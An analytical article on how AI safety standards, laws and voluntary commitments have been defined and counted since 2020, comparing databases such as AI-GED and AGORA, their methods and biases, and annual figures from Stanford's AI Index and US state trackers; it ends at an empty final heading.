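# The growth of AI safety standards, risk management frameworks and voluntary commitments since 2020

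## What counts as an AI safety instrument

AI safety instruments are the formal documents and programmes through which governments, companies, standards bodies and non-profit groups try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some are laws that carry fines, which lawyers call hard law because courts and regulators can enforce them. Most are soft law, which sets expectations that nobody can enforce in court. Soft law includes strategies, risk management guides, technical standards, and pledges that a company can drop when it likes. Hundreds of these instruments have appeared since 2020.

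There are hundreds of instruments, but the exact number depends on the definition used. One of the wider definitions comes from *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, which introduced the AI Governance Ecosystem Database (AI-GED), a list of 734 entries up to the end of 2024. It defines an instrument as any formal initiative, binding or not, that aims to "regulate, guide, or influence" the development and deployment of AI. The word "regulation" is also used loosely. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, contrasts the UK's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no legally binding requirement, with the EU's AI Act, under which companies that break the rules face financial penalties.

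### Safety and alignment

Researchers use "AI safety" in at least two ways, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found both in the field's own statements. The term can cover any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, or mainly work on catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause in future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broader definition, and complain that in practice researchers treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

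Much of the research published as AI safety concerns risks more mundane than catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they address into eight kinds. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, and the next two with systems that people cannot monitor and systems with badly specified goals. Privacy is not among the eight. The search terms ("safe", "robust" and "align" with their variants) biased the sample towards robustness, and the search ended in November 2023, so the ranking is a rough guide to the field at that date.

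Governments define "safety" far more widely. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the meeting at Bletchley Park, acknowledges that AI safety has no agreed definition and uses the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect one person or the whole world, and may be physical, psychological or economic. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* adds social harm. The summit briefing also sets out a much narrower agenda for the meeting itself, which the hosts limited to misuse (such as using AI to mount a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums.

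Even whether AI safety covers misuse is disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits "safety" to unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, a policy against AI-assisted bioweapons, which the UK put first on its safety agenda, is at least partly a security policy.

AI-GED does not separate the two. Its label "safety, security, and robustness" covers reliable and secure algorithms, protection against misuse, and safeguards for data privacy, so a guideline on handling personal data can qualify. The compilers created this merged label between editions. The Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024) describes an earlier version with 473 entries, in which privacy and robustness each had their own label and "safety and security" applied to 177 entries, or 37%. In the 2025 edition, the merged label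 applies to 391 of 734 entries, or 53%. The merger alone could account for that rise, so the rise is not evidence of a shift towards safety.

The Igarapé Institute describes AI-GED as a database of instruments on safety and alignment, but 343 of its 734 entries carry no safety label. An entry can have several labels, and 364 entries have one for promoting AI research and investment. The total is closer to a count of AI policy in general, and citing it as a count of safety measures overstates their number considerably.

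"Alignment" has a similar history. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common research definition, in which an AI system is aligned if its goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. Scientists cannot yet tell what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment work means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Policy documents usually use the term more loosely, to mean that AI should respect human values. The Igarapé Institute lists the OECD's AI principles, the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the EU AI Act as efforts to "align" AI, and in that sense writing a company ethics code also counts as alignment.

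Safety engineers object to both usages. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats alignment as one kind of system requirement and warns that developers who equate it with safety can call a product safe because it does what they intended, even if it harms other people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses the older engineering definition from an international standards guide, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Unlike a list of values, this definition requires someone to state how much risk is tolerable.

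Name changes also complicate counts of AI safety instruments. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes this as a possible narrowing of focus, and notes that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. The results of a keyword search for "safety" therefore depend partly on a translator's choice and partly on what an institute called itself that year.

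### Types and issuers

AI-GED sorts its entries into seven types. The definitions below condense the Igarapé Institute's own; the last column is an inference from them.

| Type | Definition | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An enforceable rule that a legislature enacts, with rights, duties and penalties | Everyone within its scope |
| Binding agreement | A formal commitment with mandatory compliance | The issuer and the signatories |
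| National strategy | A national government's long-term vision, objectives and priorities for AI | No one, though laws and programmes may follow |
| Government programme | Activities that a government body runs with dedicated money, staff or materials to meet an AI policy objective | At most the government itself |
| Recommendation | Advice from an authoritative body | No one |
| Voluntary commitment | An organisation's own pledge to take certain actions or reach certain goals | No one; the organisation decides whether to comply |
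| Report | Facts, analysis and findings that inform a decision | No one |

The "law" type includes proposed laws as well as enacted ones, and the Igarapé Institute notes that most of the laws and agreements it counts as binding were still proposals in January 2025. Government programmes, the largest type, are hard to classify as binding or voluntary. The Igarapé Institute called them "technically binding" in 2024 but added that they do not regulate AI risks, since most of them fund research or create conditions for the industry to grow. In 2025 it grouped them with the non-binding instruments. That seems right to me as a description of their effect on developers, since a new government research fund doesn't require developers to change what they do.

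The database also records who issued each entry, under five headings:

- **Government:** national or local public bodies.
- **Intergovernmental or supranational organisations:** bodies that coordinate policy across several countries, such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.
- **Private companies:** single firms, and also their alliances and federations.
- **Civil society:** non-profit and advocacy groups.
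- **Academic and research institutions:** universities and research centres that work on AI governance.

The seven types include neither "technical standard" nor "risk management framework". A technical standard is a specification of requirements, methods or terms that the members of a standards body agree on. A risk management framework sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, treat and monitor the risks from its AI. The Igarapé Institute names both as examples of what AI-GED covers, but both need their own counts because the type column does not separate them from other instruments. A framework from a government agency, for example, would be listed as a recommendation, along with other official advice.

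Those counts can't rely on titles. The Australian government's "Voluntary AI Safety Standard" was official guidance to industry, not the product of a standards body. In October 2025, the government developed it into "Guidance for AI Adoption", according to its *Terms and definitions*. A search for "standard" would find only the first document.

### Four documents, classified

Four well-known documents show how the scheme works and where it is hard to apply. AI-GED lists the AI Act as a law, but the other rows are based on the database's definitions, not its entries.

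| Document | Type | Issuer | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Recommendation | Government | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation | Recommendation, for want of a closer type | Two international standards bodies, with no heading of their own | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary commitment | Companies, or the host governments | No |
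| EU AI Act | Law | Supranational organisation | Yes |

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as "organizational process standards", although one comes from a government agency and the other from standards bodies. Under AI-GED's scheme, the same set of documents would include fewer standards and more recommendations than under Schiff's. Schiff also points out that a voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice once a law refers to it. The "No" in the last column therefore describes only the document itself, and a company may still find the standard binding in practice if its regulator or customer insists on it.

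It is unclear who issued the Seoul commitments. AI companies made the pledges at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, and AI-GED's definition of a voluntary commitment suggests that the issuer is the organisation making the promise. But *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, attributes them to the two governments. The choice determines whether they are counted under industry or states. It is also unclear how many instruments to count. The signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' own policies linking dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models to the safeguards those capabilities require. A compiler could count one pledge, one per company, or the pledge and every framework that followed.

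The EU AI Act is a law, but its date is open to argument. The Igarapé Institute lists the European Commission as the issuer and 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, as the year. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The institute's 2024 bulletin reports that the EU published a draft in 2023. The choice of date hardly matters in a list of laws, but in a chart of new instruments per year, using 2021 instead of 2024 places the Act three years earlier, before the release of ChatGPT.

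### Stock and flow

The stock is the total number of instruments at a given date, and the flow is the number of new ones in a given period. Suppose a database starts with 100 documents, and issuers add 40 in the first year, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. The stock rises to 140, then 170, then 190, so reporting only the stock would show growth every year even though the flow has halved.

The Igarapé Institute writes that measures to regulate AI "expanded dramatically from 2021 onward", citing a cumulative total of 458 instruments by 2021 and 657 by 2023. That is 199 new entries in two years, fewer than the 248 the same database has for 2018 and 2019.

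Anyone counting the stock of instruments must also decide whether to include those no longer in force. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and revoked by the Trump administration in January 2025, belongs in a count of documents ever issued but not in a count of documents in force. AI-GED's total of 734 is the sum of its yearly entries, so it counts documents ever issued. Flow counts understate the most recent years, because compilers often find a document years after its publication.

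### The principles of 2016 to 2019

AI-GED lists nine instruments for 2016, 51 for 2017, 118 for 2018 and 130 for 2019. Its total by the end of 2019 was 319, and it has another 415 entries for 2020 to 2024. Many of the early instruments were sets of ethical principles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar principles, and Canada issued what many count as the first national AI strategy. Companies such as Google and Microsoft wrote their own principles, and in 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation that later national strategies drew on. Safety was one value among several in these texts. The OECD listed "robustness, security and safety" beside inclusive growth, fairness, transparency and accountability, which partly explains why the word "safety" still has such a broad meaning in policy. Almost all of these early instruments were soft law. There were already enough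 sets of principles for researchers to start cataloguing them, and three of those catalogues, from AlgorithmWatch, from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, and from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, later became sources for AI-GED.

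## How databases find and count instruments

No central register of AI policy exists, so anyone who wants to count the documents has to find them, decide which ones belong, settle what counts as one document, remove duplicates, label the entries and keep the list current. A different choice at any of these steps can change the total by hundreds. The Igarapé Institute, for example, built AI-GED mostly from lists compiled by others, so gaps in those lists affect its total.

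### Finding documents

The Igarapé Institute names nine sources for AI-GED, although two are the February and November 2024 issues of the same law firm's bulletin. The largest source, the OECD's policy observatory, supplies 47% of the entries, or about 345. The observatory is a live repository of public policy on AI, and it held more than 800 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU when the institute's researchers consulted it in January 2025. It excludes private companies and civil society, which the institute acknowledges may bias AI-GED's figures.

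Documents from companies and non-profit groups had to come from somewhere else, and the main suppliers were three inventories of ethics guidelines:

- AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, collected frameworks and guidelines that set out principles for the ethical use of automated decision-making.
- Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed documents in which organisations set out non-legal norms for AI. They left out academic and legal sources and published in September 2019.
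- Fjeld and colleagues, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared ethical and rights-based sets of AI principles and published in early 2020.

Together these inventories supply 37% of AI-GED's entries from the Global North and 14% of those from the Global South, or roughly 215 entries in total if each has only one source.

All three sources stopped being updated early. AI-GED's methodological note dates AlgorithmWatch's last update to April 2020, so the database relies mainly on its compilers' own searches for anything companies and non-profits published later. A drop in company documents after 2020 could therefore reflect gaps in the sources rather than companies publishing less. However, an endnote in the same publication gives AlgorithmWatch's coverage as 2021 to 2023, so the date is uncertain. If the endnote is right, the gap begins about three years later.

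The compilers found 11% of the northern entries and 19% of the southern ones through their own searches. They searched Google for terms such as a country's name plus "AI policy", and picked up leads from podcasts and a YouTube news channel. This was probably the only practical way to find many documents from poorer countries, but another team would struggle to reproduce the list. The remaining sources, law firms' regulatory trackers and a think tank's report on national AI safety institutes, each supply only a few per cent.

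AGORA, the archive begun at Georgetown and Purdue universities, starts from official records. According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, screeners work through Congress.gov for US bills and the Federal Register for US regulations. The screeners also check unofficial compilations, including the OECD's observatory. AI-GED draws on the observatory too, so a trend that appears in both databases has less independent support than it seems to.

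AGORA aims for complete coverage only of the US federal government. Its target, according to the *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown project that maintains the archive, is to include all in-scope executive orders since 2020 and all in-scope federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed in that period, with a lag of a few months at most. The team collects documents from US states and the rest of the world "ad hoc", and warns that this part of the collection may be neither complete nor representative.

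As a result, most of the documents in AGORA are from the US federal government. In July 2024, 140 of the 168 instruments that Arnold and colleagues had fully annotated were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. At the public launch, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy* described a collection that also had hundreds of documents from states, agencies, international bodies and other countries, especially China. Even so, the 684 US federal documents that Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) drew from AGORA for *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* made up about two thirds of the whole archive.

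### Deciding what belongs

AI-GED excludes OECD entries about technology in general and keeps only those with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. It also excludes entries from before 2017, on the grounds that Canada's AI strategy of that year was the first national one.

The title rule is quick to apply and anyone can check it, but it excludes a digital strategy with a long chapter on AI and includes a small grant scheme with "AI" in its name. The date rule applies only to the OECD entries, which make up nearly half the database. AI-GED's jump from nine instruments in 2016 to 51 in 2017 is partly a product of this rule, because entries from the OECD, its largest source, are included only from 2017.

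AGORA's screeners read each document and include laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. "Directly" excludes general laws that happen to apply to AI, so the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is out, but guidance on how that Act applies to discriminatory AI is in. Texts that mention AI only in passing, or in a preamble with no legal effect, don't meet the "substantively" requirement. A text need not use the term "artificial intelligence", so a rule on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify.

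AGORA's inclusion rule is fairly broad in practice. The documents that Hung and colleagues analysed include one section of an act on flood monitoring. That section concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research priority. It qualifies under the rule, but few people would call it an AI safety measure.

The archive also includes proposals, but it labels each document as proposed, enacted or defunct, so a researcher can count only the laws in force. Without this filter, the count includes bills that may never pass. Hung and colleagues kept both enacted and proposed documents, so they describe their results as a measure of attention rather than regulation.

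One person decides whether a document enters AGORA. Arnold and colleagues encourage screeners to consult the team on hard cases, and hoped to add a second screener when they had the staff. Neither they nor the Igarapé Institute reports testing whether two screeners would admit the same documents. For counting instruments, this is probably the most serious gap in both databases' methods, because screening determines the total and later steps only describe the documents admitted.

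### One document or many

The OECD's database lists the components of a policy in separate rows, by type of policy instrument. When the Igarapé Institute's researchers used the OECD's data for AI-GED, they kept only the top-level policy. A national strategy that comes with a grant scheme and an advisory council might take up three rows in the OECD's data and one in AI-GED.

AGORA's annotators do more splitting, but only for certain laws. They look for "packages", large documents that cover many subjects and include some provisions on AI. They enter each distinct AI provision as a separate document. Their standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the law on the US armed forces that Congress passes every year.

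Suppose that one year's defence act contains 30 separate provisions on AI. (The number is invented, for illustration.) The three obvious ways of counting it give very different answers:

- A lawyer counting statutes would count one.
- A compiler applying AI-GED's title rule would count none, because the act's name does not mention AI.
- An AGORA annotator would create 30 entries, all with the same date of enactment.

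The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* website has a separate collection of provisions for each defence act from fiscal year 2021 to 2026. If each act had 30 provisions, the six acts would become 180 entries.

Splitting suits AGORA's main purpose of letting people study what each provision requires. It is awkward for measuring growth, because the total then depends on how legislators bundle their work. If Congress had passed the same 30 provisions as a single act entirely about AI, that act would not have been a package, and AGORA would have gained one document instead of 30. The EU AI Act is also entirely about AI, so under the same definition it would count once, the same as the weather fellowship. Hung and colleagues list among the limits of their own study that it gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action.

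AGORA's annotators also divide most documents into segments so that they can label each passage separately. The segments are stored in their own table, and AGORA does not count them as instruments. Counting the rows in that table would greatly overstate the number of instruments.

Duplicates cause the opposite problem, since compilers can find the same document through several sources. AI-GED allows an entry to have more than one source, which suggests that its compilers merged the overlaps they noticed, but the methodological note does not explain how they matched entries. Renamed documents are harder to count. For example, Australia's voluntary standard and the guidance that grew out of it could reasonably be one instrument or two. AGORA's screeners look up the authoritative text of each document, usually on the issuer's website, and give it a numerical identifier. These steps should make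 exact duplicates easier to catch, but they do not settle how to count successive versions.

### Labelling the entries

Every breakdown by type, issuer or subject depends on how instruments are labelled, though the total does not. For AI-GED, the compilers adapted their list of principles from the OECD's and individually coded the entries that came from elsewhere. Their methodological note does not mention a second coder or a test of agreement between coders. At least one published table appears to contain a mistake, probably two swapped labels. It lists three instruments for upper-middle-income countries and 105 for low-income ones, but China alone, which the World Bank places in the upper-middle group, has 27.

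AGORA has a stricter procedure. An annotator reads the document and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the sectors in which people use AI. The "evaluation" code, for example, applies if the document requires or encourages systematic testing of AI systems. A second annotator then reviews the work, and the two discuss any disagreements.

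To test the procedure, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 instruments to two separate pairs of annotators and compared the results. They report a Guilford's g of 91.4 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.83. Both statistics adjust for the agreement that coders would reach by luck. If *p* is the share of decisions on which the two pairs agree, and *e* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then:

adjusted agreement = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

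A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a yes-or-no code, Guilford's g sets *e* at one half, which reduces the formula to 2*p* − 1. Gwet's AC1 sets *e* at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "yes" answers.

The figure of 0.83 reported as AC1 is probably Guilford's g. If 91.4 is the plain percentage of agreement, the formula for g gives 2 × 0.914 − 1, or 0.83. The lowest scores for any single code, 71.4 and 0.43, fit the same formula. The mislabelling would not weaken AGORA's case, because AC1 is never lower than g on the same data.

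A bigger reservation is that annotators often agree simply because both leave a code blank. The average instrument had 10.2 of the 77 codes, or 13%, and two people ticking codes at random at that rate would agree on about 77% of decisions. Agreement of 91.4% is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it sounds. On the code with the lowest agreement, the pairs agreed on 15 of the 21 instruments.

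### Classification by language model

Human annotation is slow, and researchers at MIT have tried to speed it up with a language model. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the method in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* with staff of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the parent body of the Emerging Technology Observatory. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents from AGORA. An April 2026 update from the MIT AI Risk Repository, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

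The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. Hung and colleagues define 1 as no mention of the risk, 2 as a brief mention with no specific measures, and 3 as clear measures described at some length, typically a paragraph or more. The model scores 14 economic sectors in a similar way.

Six documents are a thin basis for trusting more than 950 classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions in its *AI Governance Map* that the collection consists mostly of English-language documents proposed by US government bodies and should not be treated as representative of the world. It also cautions that the model tends to find coverage of a risk where a document merely uses the language of governance, so the scores indicate broad patterns, not precise measurements. The Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

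CSET's summary of the pilot listed "governance failure", the risk that oversight of AI proves inadequate, among the most covered risks. A later note from the MIT AI Risk Initiative withdraws that finding because the model does not apply the category accurately enough. Under the scoring guide that Hung and colleagues reproduce, the model should count only documents that describe how governance might fail, but it still counted 267 of their 684 documents.

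Even with these errors, the scores roughly show how much a count falls under a stricter rule. Of the 684 federal documents, 123 mention the risk of AI with dangerous capabilities, and 40 of those describe measures in detail. Only 38 mention AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and 10 cover it in detail. Because the model tends to overstate coverage, even these small numbers may be too high.

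### Keeping the list current

AGORA's maintainers publish a new version about once a month. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2025) is version 1.14.0, released in February 2025, and its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is version 1.30.0, released on 16 June 2026. The file grew from 21.6 to 37.0 megabytes between those versions, but file size is a poor measure of the number of instruments because the file includes full texts. The release notes do not include a document count. CSET puts the collection at "1,000+", and MIT's map is based on a snapshot of about 1,000 documents from 23 March 2026.

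In July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully annotated instruments and another 278 that had passed screening. The archive has more than doubled in under two years, but most of that growth probably comes from annotators working through a backlog. The size of successive releases therefore does not measure how fast governments are writing rules.

Dates inside the database are a better guide, provided everyone uses the same kind of date. AGORA records both when an issuer proposed a document and when its status last changed, and these dates can be years apart for a law such as the EU AI Act.

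The Igarapé Institute says the apparent dip in AI-GED's figures for 2024 may be due to late entry, meaning that documents are added years after their publication. Late entry may soon have a larger effect on AGORA. Its maintainers say their next priorities are US state laws, Chinese central government documents and major corporate commitments, and CSET has brought in teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University to help find and annotate documents. If they succeed, the totals for past years will rise, and the additions may show that much of the US tilt came from where people had looked.

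### The databases compared

| Database | Scope | Unit | Size | Cut-off | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD policy observatory | Public policies on AI from 69 countries, territories and the EU | A policy, with separate rows for its components | More than 800 initiatives | Live; size as of January 2025 | No companies or non-profit groups |
| AI-GED | Binding and non-binding initiatives from all kinds of issuer, worldwide | A whole policy or document | 734 | End of 2024 | Inventories of company and non-profit documents that closed early, probably by April 2020 |
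| AGORA | Documents that "directly and substantively" address AI, enacted or proposed | A document, or one provision of a large act | More than 1,000 | Live; latest version June 2026 | US federal documents |
| MIT's AI Governance Map | AGORA's documents, scored by a language model | Same as AGORA | About 1,000 | 23 March 2026 | Same as AGORA, and a model that finds too much coverage |
| Federal subset of AGORA | US federal documents, enacted or proposed | Same as AGORA | 684 | Last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026 | Minor provisions count as much as major orders |

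## How many instruments appeared each year

According to AI-GED, issuers published 60 to 101 new AI instruments a year from 2020 to 2024. They had published more in 2018 and 2019. The yearly numbers below come from the Igarapé Institute, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | New instruments | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 20 | 20 | – |
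| 2017 | 51 | 71 | 255% |
| 2018 | 118 | 189 | 166% |
| 2019 | 130 | 319 | 69% |
| 2020 | 79 | 398 | 25% |
| 2021 | 60 | 458 | 15% |
| 2022 | 101 | 559 | 22% |
| 2023 | 98 | 657 | 18% |
| 2024 | 77 | 734 | 12% |

The total number of instruments grew by a factor of 2.3 in the five years after 2019, or about 18% a year. An average of 83 new instruments appeared each year in that period, compared with about 100 a year from 2017 to 2019.

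An average of 92 initiatives a year appeared from 2022 to 2024, about a third more than the average of about 70 in 2020 and 2021. The Igarapé Institute writes that initiatives surged "particularly in the last three years", but that is true only in comparison with 2020 and 2021.

Much of the dip and recovery comes from Europe and Central Asia, where the number of new instruments fell from 45 in 2020 to 16 in 2021, rose to 52 in 2022 and fell to 25 in 2023. Excluding that region, the annual count fell from 73 in 2019 to 34 in 2020, rose every year to reach 73 again in 2023, and then fell to 55 in 2024. The Igarapé Institute doesn't explain that region's swings, which could reflect a real policy cycle or uneven record-keeping.

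### The two editions of AI-GED

The edition of December 2023, with 473 entries, gave a very different picture of the most recent years.

| Year | December 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| 2018 | 116 | 118 | +2 |
| 2019 | 121 | 130 | +9 |
| 2020 | 77 | 79 | +2 |
| 2021 | 52 | 60 | +8 |
| 2022 | 24 | 101 | +77 |
| 2023 | 15 | 98 | +83 |
| 2024 | – | 77 | – |

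In the earlier edition, the number of new instruments fell every year after 2019 and was close to zero in 2023. The Igarapé Institute suggested at the time that most countries able or willing to regulate AI might already have done so, or that the dataset might be missing some policies. The 2025 edition strongly supports the second explanation, because the count for 2022 quadrupled and the count for 2023 rose more than sixfold, while those for 2017 to 2020 barely changed.

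Delays in listing instruments can produce this pattern. Suppose a government publishes an AI strategy in November 2022 and the OECD's observatory lists it in early 2024. A count made from the observatory in December 2023 will omit the strategy, but one made in January 2025 will include it under 2022.

Wider searching can produce the same pattern. For the 2025 edition, the compilers added law firms' regulatory trackers and a think tank's report on AI safety institutes to their sources. These mostly cover recent policy and would also add entries mainly to the latest years, so the table alone can't separate the two effects.

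Judging roughly from the published shares of each source, the new trackers and the think tank's report supply about 40 entries at most, and the compilers' own searches supply about 90, some of which may already have been in the first edition. The database grew by 261, so the four main sources of the first edition must have supplied nearly 100 of the additions, even if none of the 35 entries outside the source breakdown came from them. Of those four, only the OECD's observatory was certainly still adding documents. It lists public policies, which is consistent with government bodies having issued 201 of the 261 additions. Late entry probably explains a large part of the revision, although the compilers may also have taken more from the OECD's list the second time.

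The fall in 2024, from 98 to 77, could disappear in the same way. The compilers consulted the observatory on 15 January 2025, two weeks after the year ended. They closed the previous edition just as soon after the end of 2023, and had then found only 15 of the 98 instruments they now list for that year. The same ratio would imply about 500 instruments for 2024, which is not credible because the compilers searched more widely for the later edition. But just 25 more documents would put 2024 ahead of 2022 as the busiest year since 2019.

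### How much of the 2019 peak is real

The three inventories of ethics guidelines may exaggerate the peak, because roughly 215 of AI-GED's entries come from them and all three had probably stopped adding documents by April 2020.

If all 215 entries date from 2017 to 2019, removing them would leave 84 instruments for those years, or 28 a year, and the later average of 83 would be a threefold increase rather than a decline. This is an extreme case, because some of the documents date from other years, some may appear in more than one inventory, and the compilers would have found the best-known ones anyway. But removing only 50 of them would lower the 2017–2019 average to 83, the same as the later average.

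A comparison of the two editions shows the same pattern. Governments gained 201 entries, while private companies and their alliances gained 15 and civil society gained nine. Companies were still making pledges, however, such as the Seoul commitments.

The distortion is smaller if AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which accounts for about 125 of the 215 entries, stayed open until 2023. Organisations did write many sets of principles between 2017 and 2019, so some kind of peak is real, but the decline after it may not be.

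### Laws passed each year

Laws are easier to count than ethics guidelines, because legislatures publish what they pass. The best-known annual count is in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lists 30 laws passed in 2023 and 40 in 2024, based on a search for the term "artificial intelligence" in legislation from 114 countries. Only 2022 had more than 2024, and the total since 2016 was 204.

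The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 11 laws for 2025. This figure is not comparable with the earlier count of 40 because it comes from a different series, which covers only the G20 countries and uses data from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the search now includes terms such as "machine learning", and the compilers combine it with AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks.

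Limiting the count to G20 countries would by itself cut the old figure for 2024 roughly in half, from 40 laws to between 19 and 23. Belgium and Portugal, which are not G20 countries, passed five laws each that year. The new method also changed the totals for individual countries. Russia's fell from 20 laws for 2016 to 2024 in the old series to five for 2016 to 2025 in the new one, while Japan's rose from four to ten.

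In the new series, the number of laws in 2025 was about average for the years since 2017. The country totals add up to 96 laws from 2016 to 2025, with none in 2016. Subtracting the 11 from 2025 leaves 85 for 2017 to 2024, or almost 11 a year. Stanford HAI describes legislative activity as rising since 2016. If the early years had few laws, some of the years just before 2025 must have had at least as many as 2025 did.

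The AI Index also revises its past figures. In its 2024 bulletin, the Igarapé Institute cited a Stanford figure of 37 laws for 2022. The 2025 edition of the index ranks 2022 above a year with 40 laws, so the 2022 count must have risen to at least 41, even though that edition covered fewer countries than earlier ones. Some of the increase may come from laws being entered late, in which case even official legislative records don't entirely avoid the problem.

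A keyword search also picks up laws that have little to do with AI. One of Stanford HAI's examples for 2024 is a French law on a media regulator, which mentions AI as a tool the regulator may use to detect online piracy.

### US states and federal agencies

US state AI laws are the fastest-growing of these series. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025, 20 of them in California. The previous edition of its report counted 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The count is narrow because it includes only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

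MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* also shows an increase, from 99 state laws in 2024 to 144 in 2025. State lawmakers introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The number of laws grew 45% by MultiState's count and 15% by Stanford's, mostly because the two trackers have different totals for 2024. Their totals for 2025 are nearly the same.

Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related regulations from federal agencies in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and its latest report lists 58 for 2025. Members of Congress introduced 221 AI bills in 2024, up from 171 the year before, but Congress passed only four.

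Very little of this legislation is in AI-GED, which has 12 laws in total and 19 entries of any type from North America for 2024. If AI-GED included all 131 state laws from that year, its 2024 total would be at least 189, above the 130 for 2019. Adding state laws would change the 2019 total much less, because states were still passing fewer than 10 a year in 2020. Whether the number of new AI instruments per year peaked in 2019 or has kept growing therefore depends partly on whether US state laws are counted.

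### AGORA by date

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) plots the dates of the 947 AGORA documents used in its question-answering system. The vast majority fall in the last three years, with a large spike at the beginning of 2025.

The spike may not reflect rapid growth, because each document is dated by its most recent activity, not its first publication. A bill introduced in 2023 would move to 2025 if its status changed that year. More than half the documents come from Congress, whose two-year term ended on 3 January 2025, when all unpassed bills lapsed. Much of the spike may therefore consist of old bills expiring.

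Looking only at enacted laws avoids that problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most are provisions of the annual defence acts, and the largest group comes from the act for fiscal year 2023, which Congress passed in December 2022. The series is small and depends heavily on one type of law, but it shows no sign of steady acceleration.

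The OECD's observatory can't settle the matter, because it is AI-GED's main source and its published total is a stock.

### Where the series agree

The table puts the available annual figures side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-GED, all types of instrument | 101 | 98 | 77 | – |
| National laws, 116 countries and territories (Stanford HAI, 2025 edition) | More than 40 | 30 | 40 | – |
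| National laws, G20 only (Stanford HAI, 2026 edition) | – | – | – | 11 |
| US state laws (Stanford HAI, both editions) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US state laws (MultiState) | – | – | 99 | 144 |
| US federal regulations (Stanford HAI, both editions) | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |

Issuers have probably been more active since 2022 than they were at the start of the decade. AI-GED and the older law series both show more activity in 2022 than in 2020 or 2021, and the state series shows far more now than in 2020.

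AI-GED's count falls in 2024, while every law series with figures for both 2023 and 2024 rises. Stanford HAI also reports that more countries, especially emerging economies, adopted national AI strategies in 2024 and 2025. A general slump in 2024 is therefore unlikely, but governments could have shifted from soft law to legislation, which would lower AI-GED's count and raise the law counts.

Most of the evidence for 2025 is from the United States, and it suggests that growth continued in the states while federal regulation levelled off. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. Our World in Data expects to update its national series next in April 2027.

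### Gross and net counts

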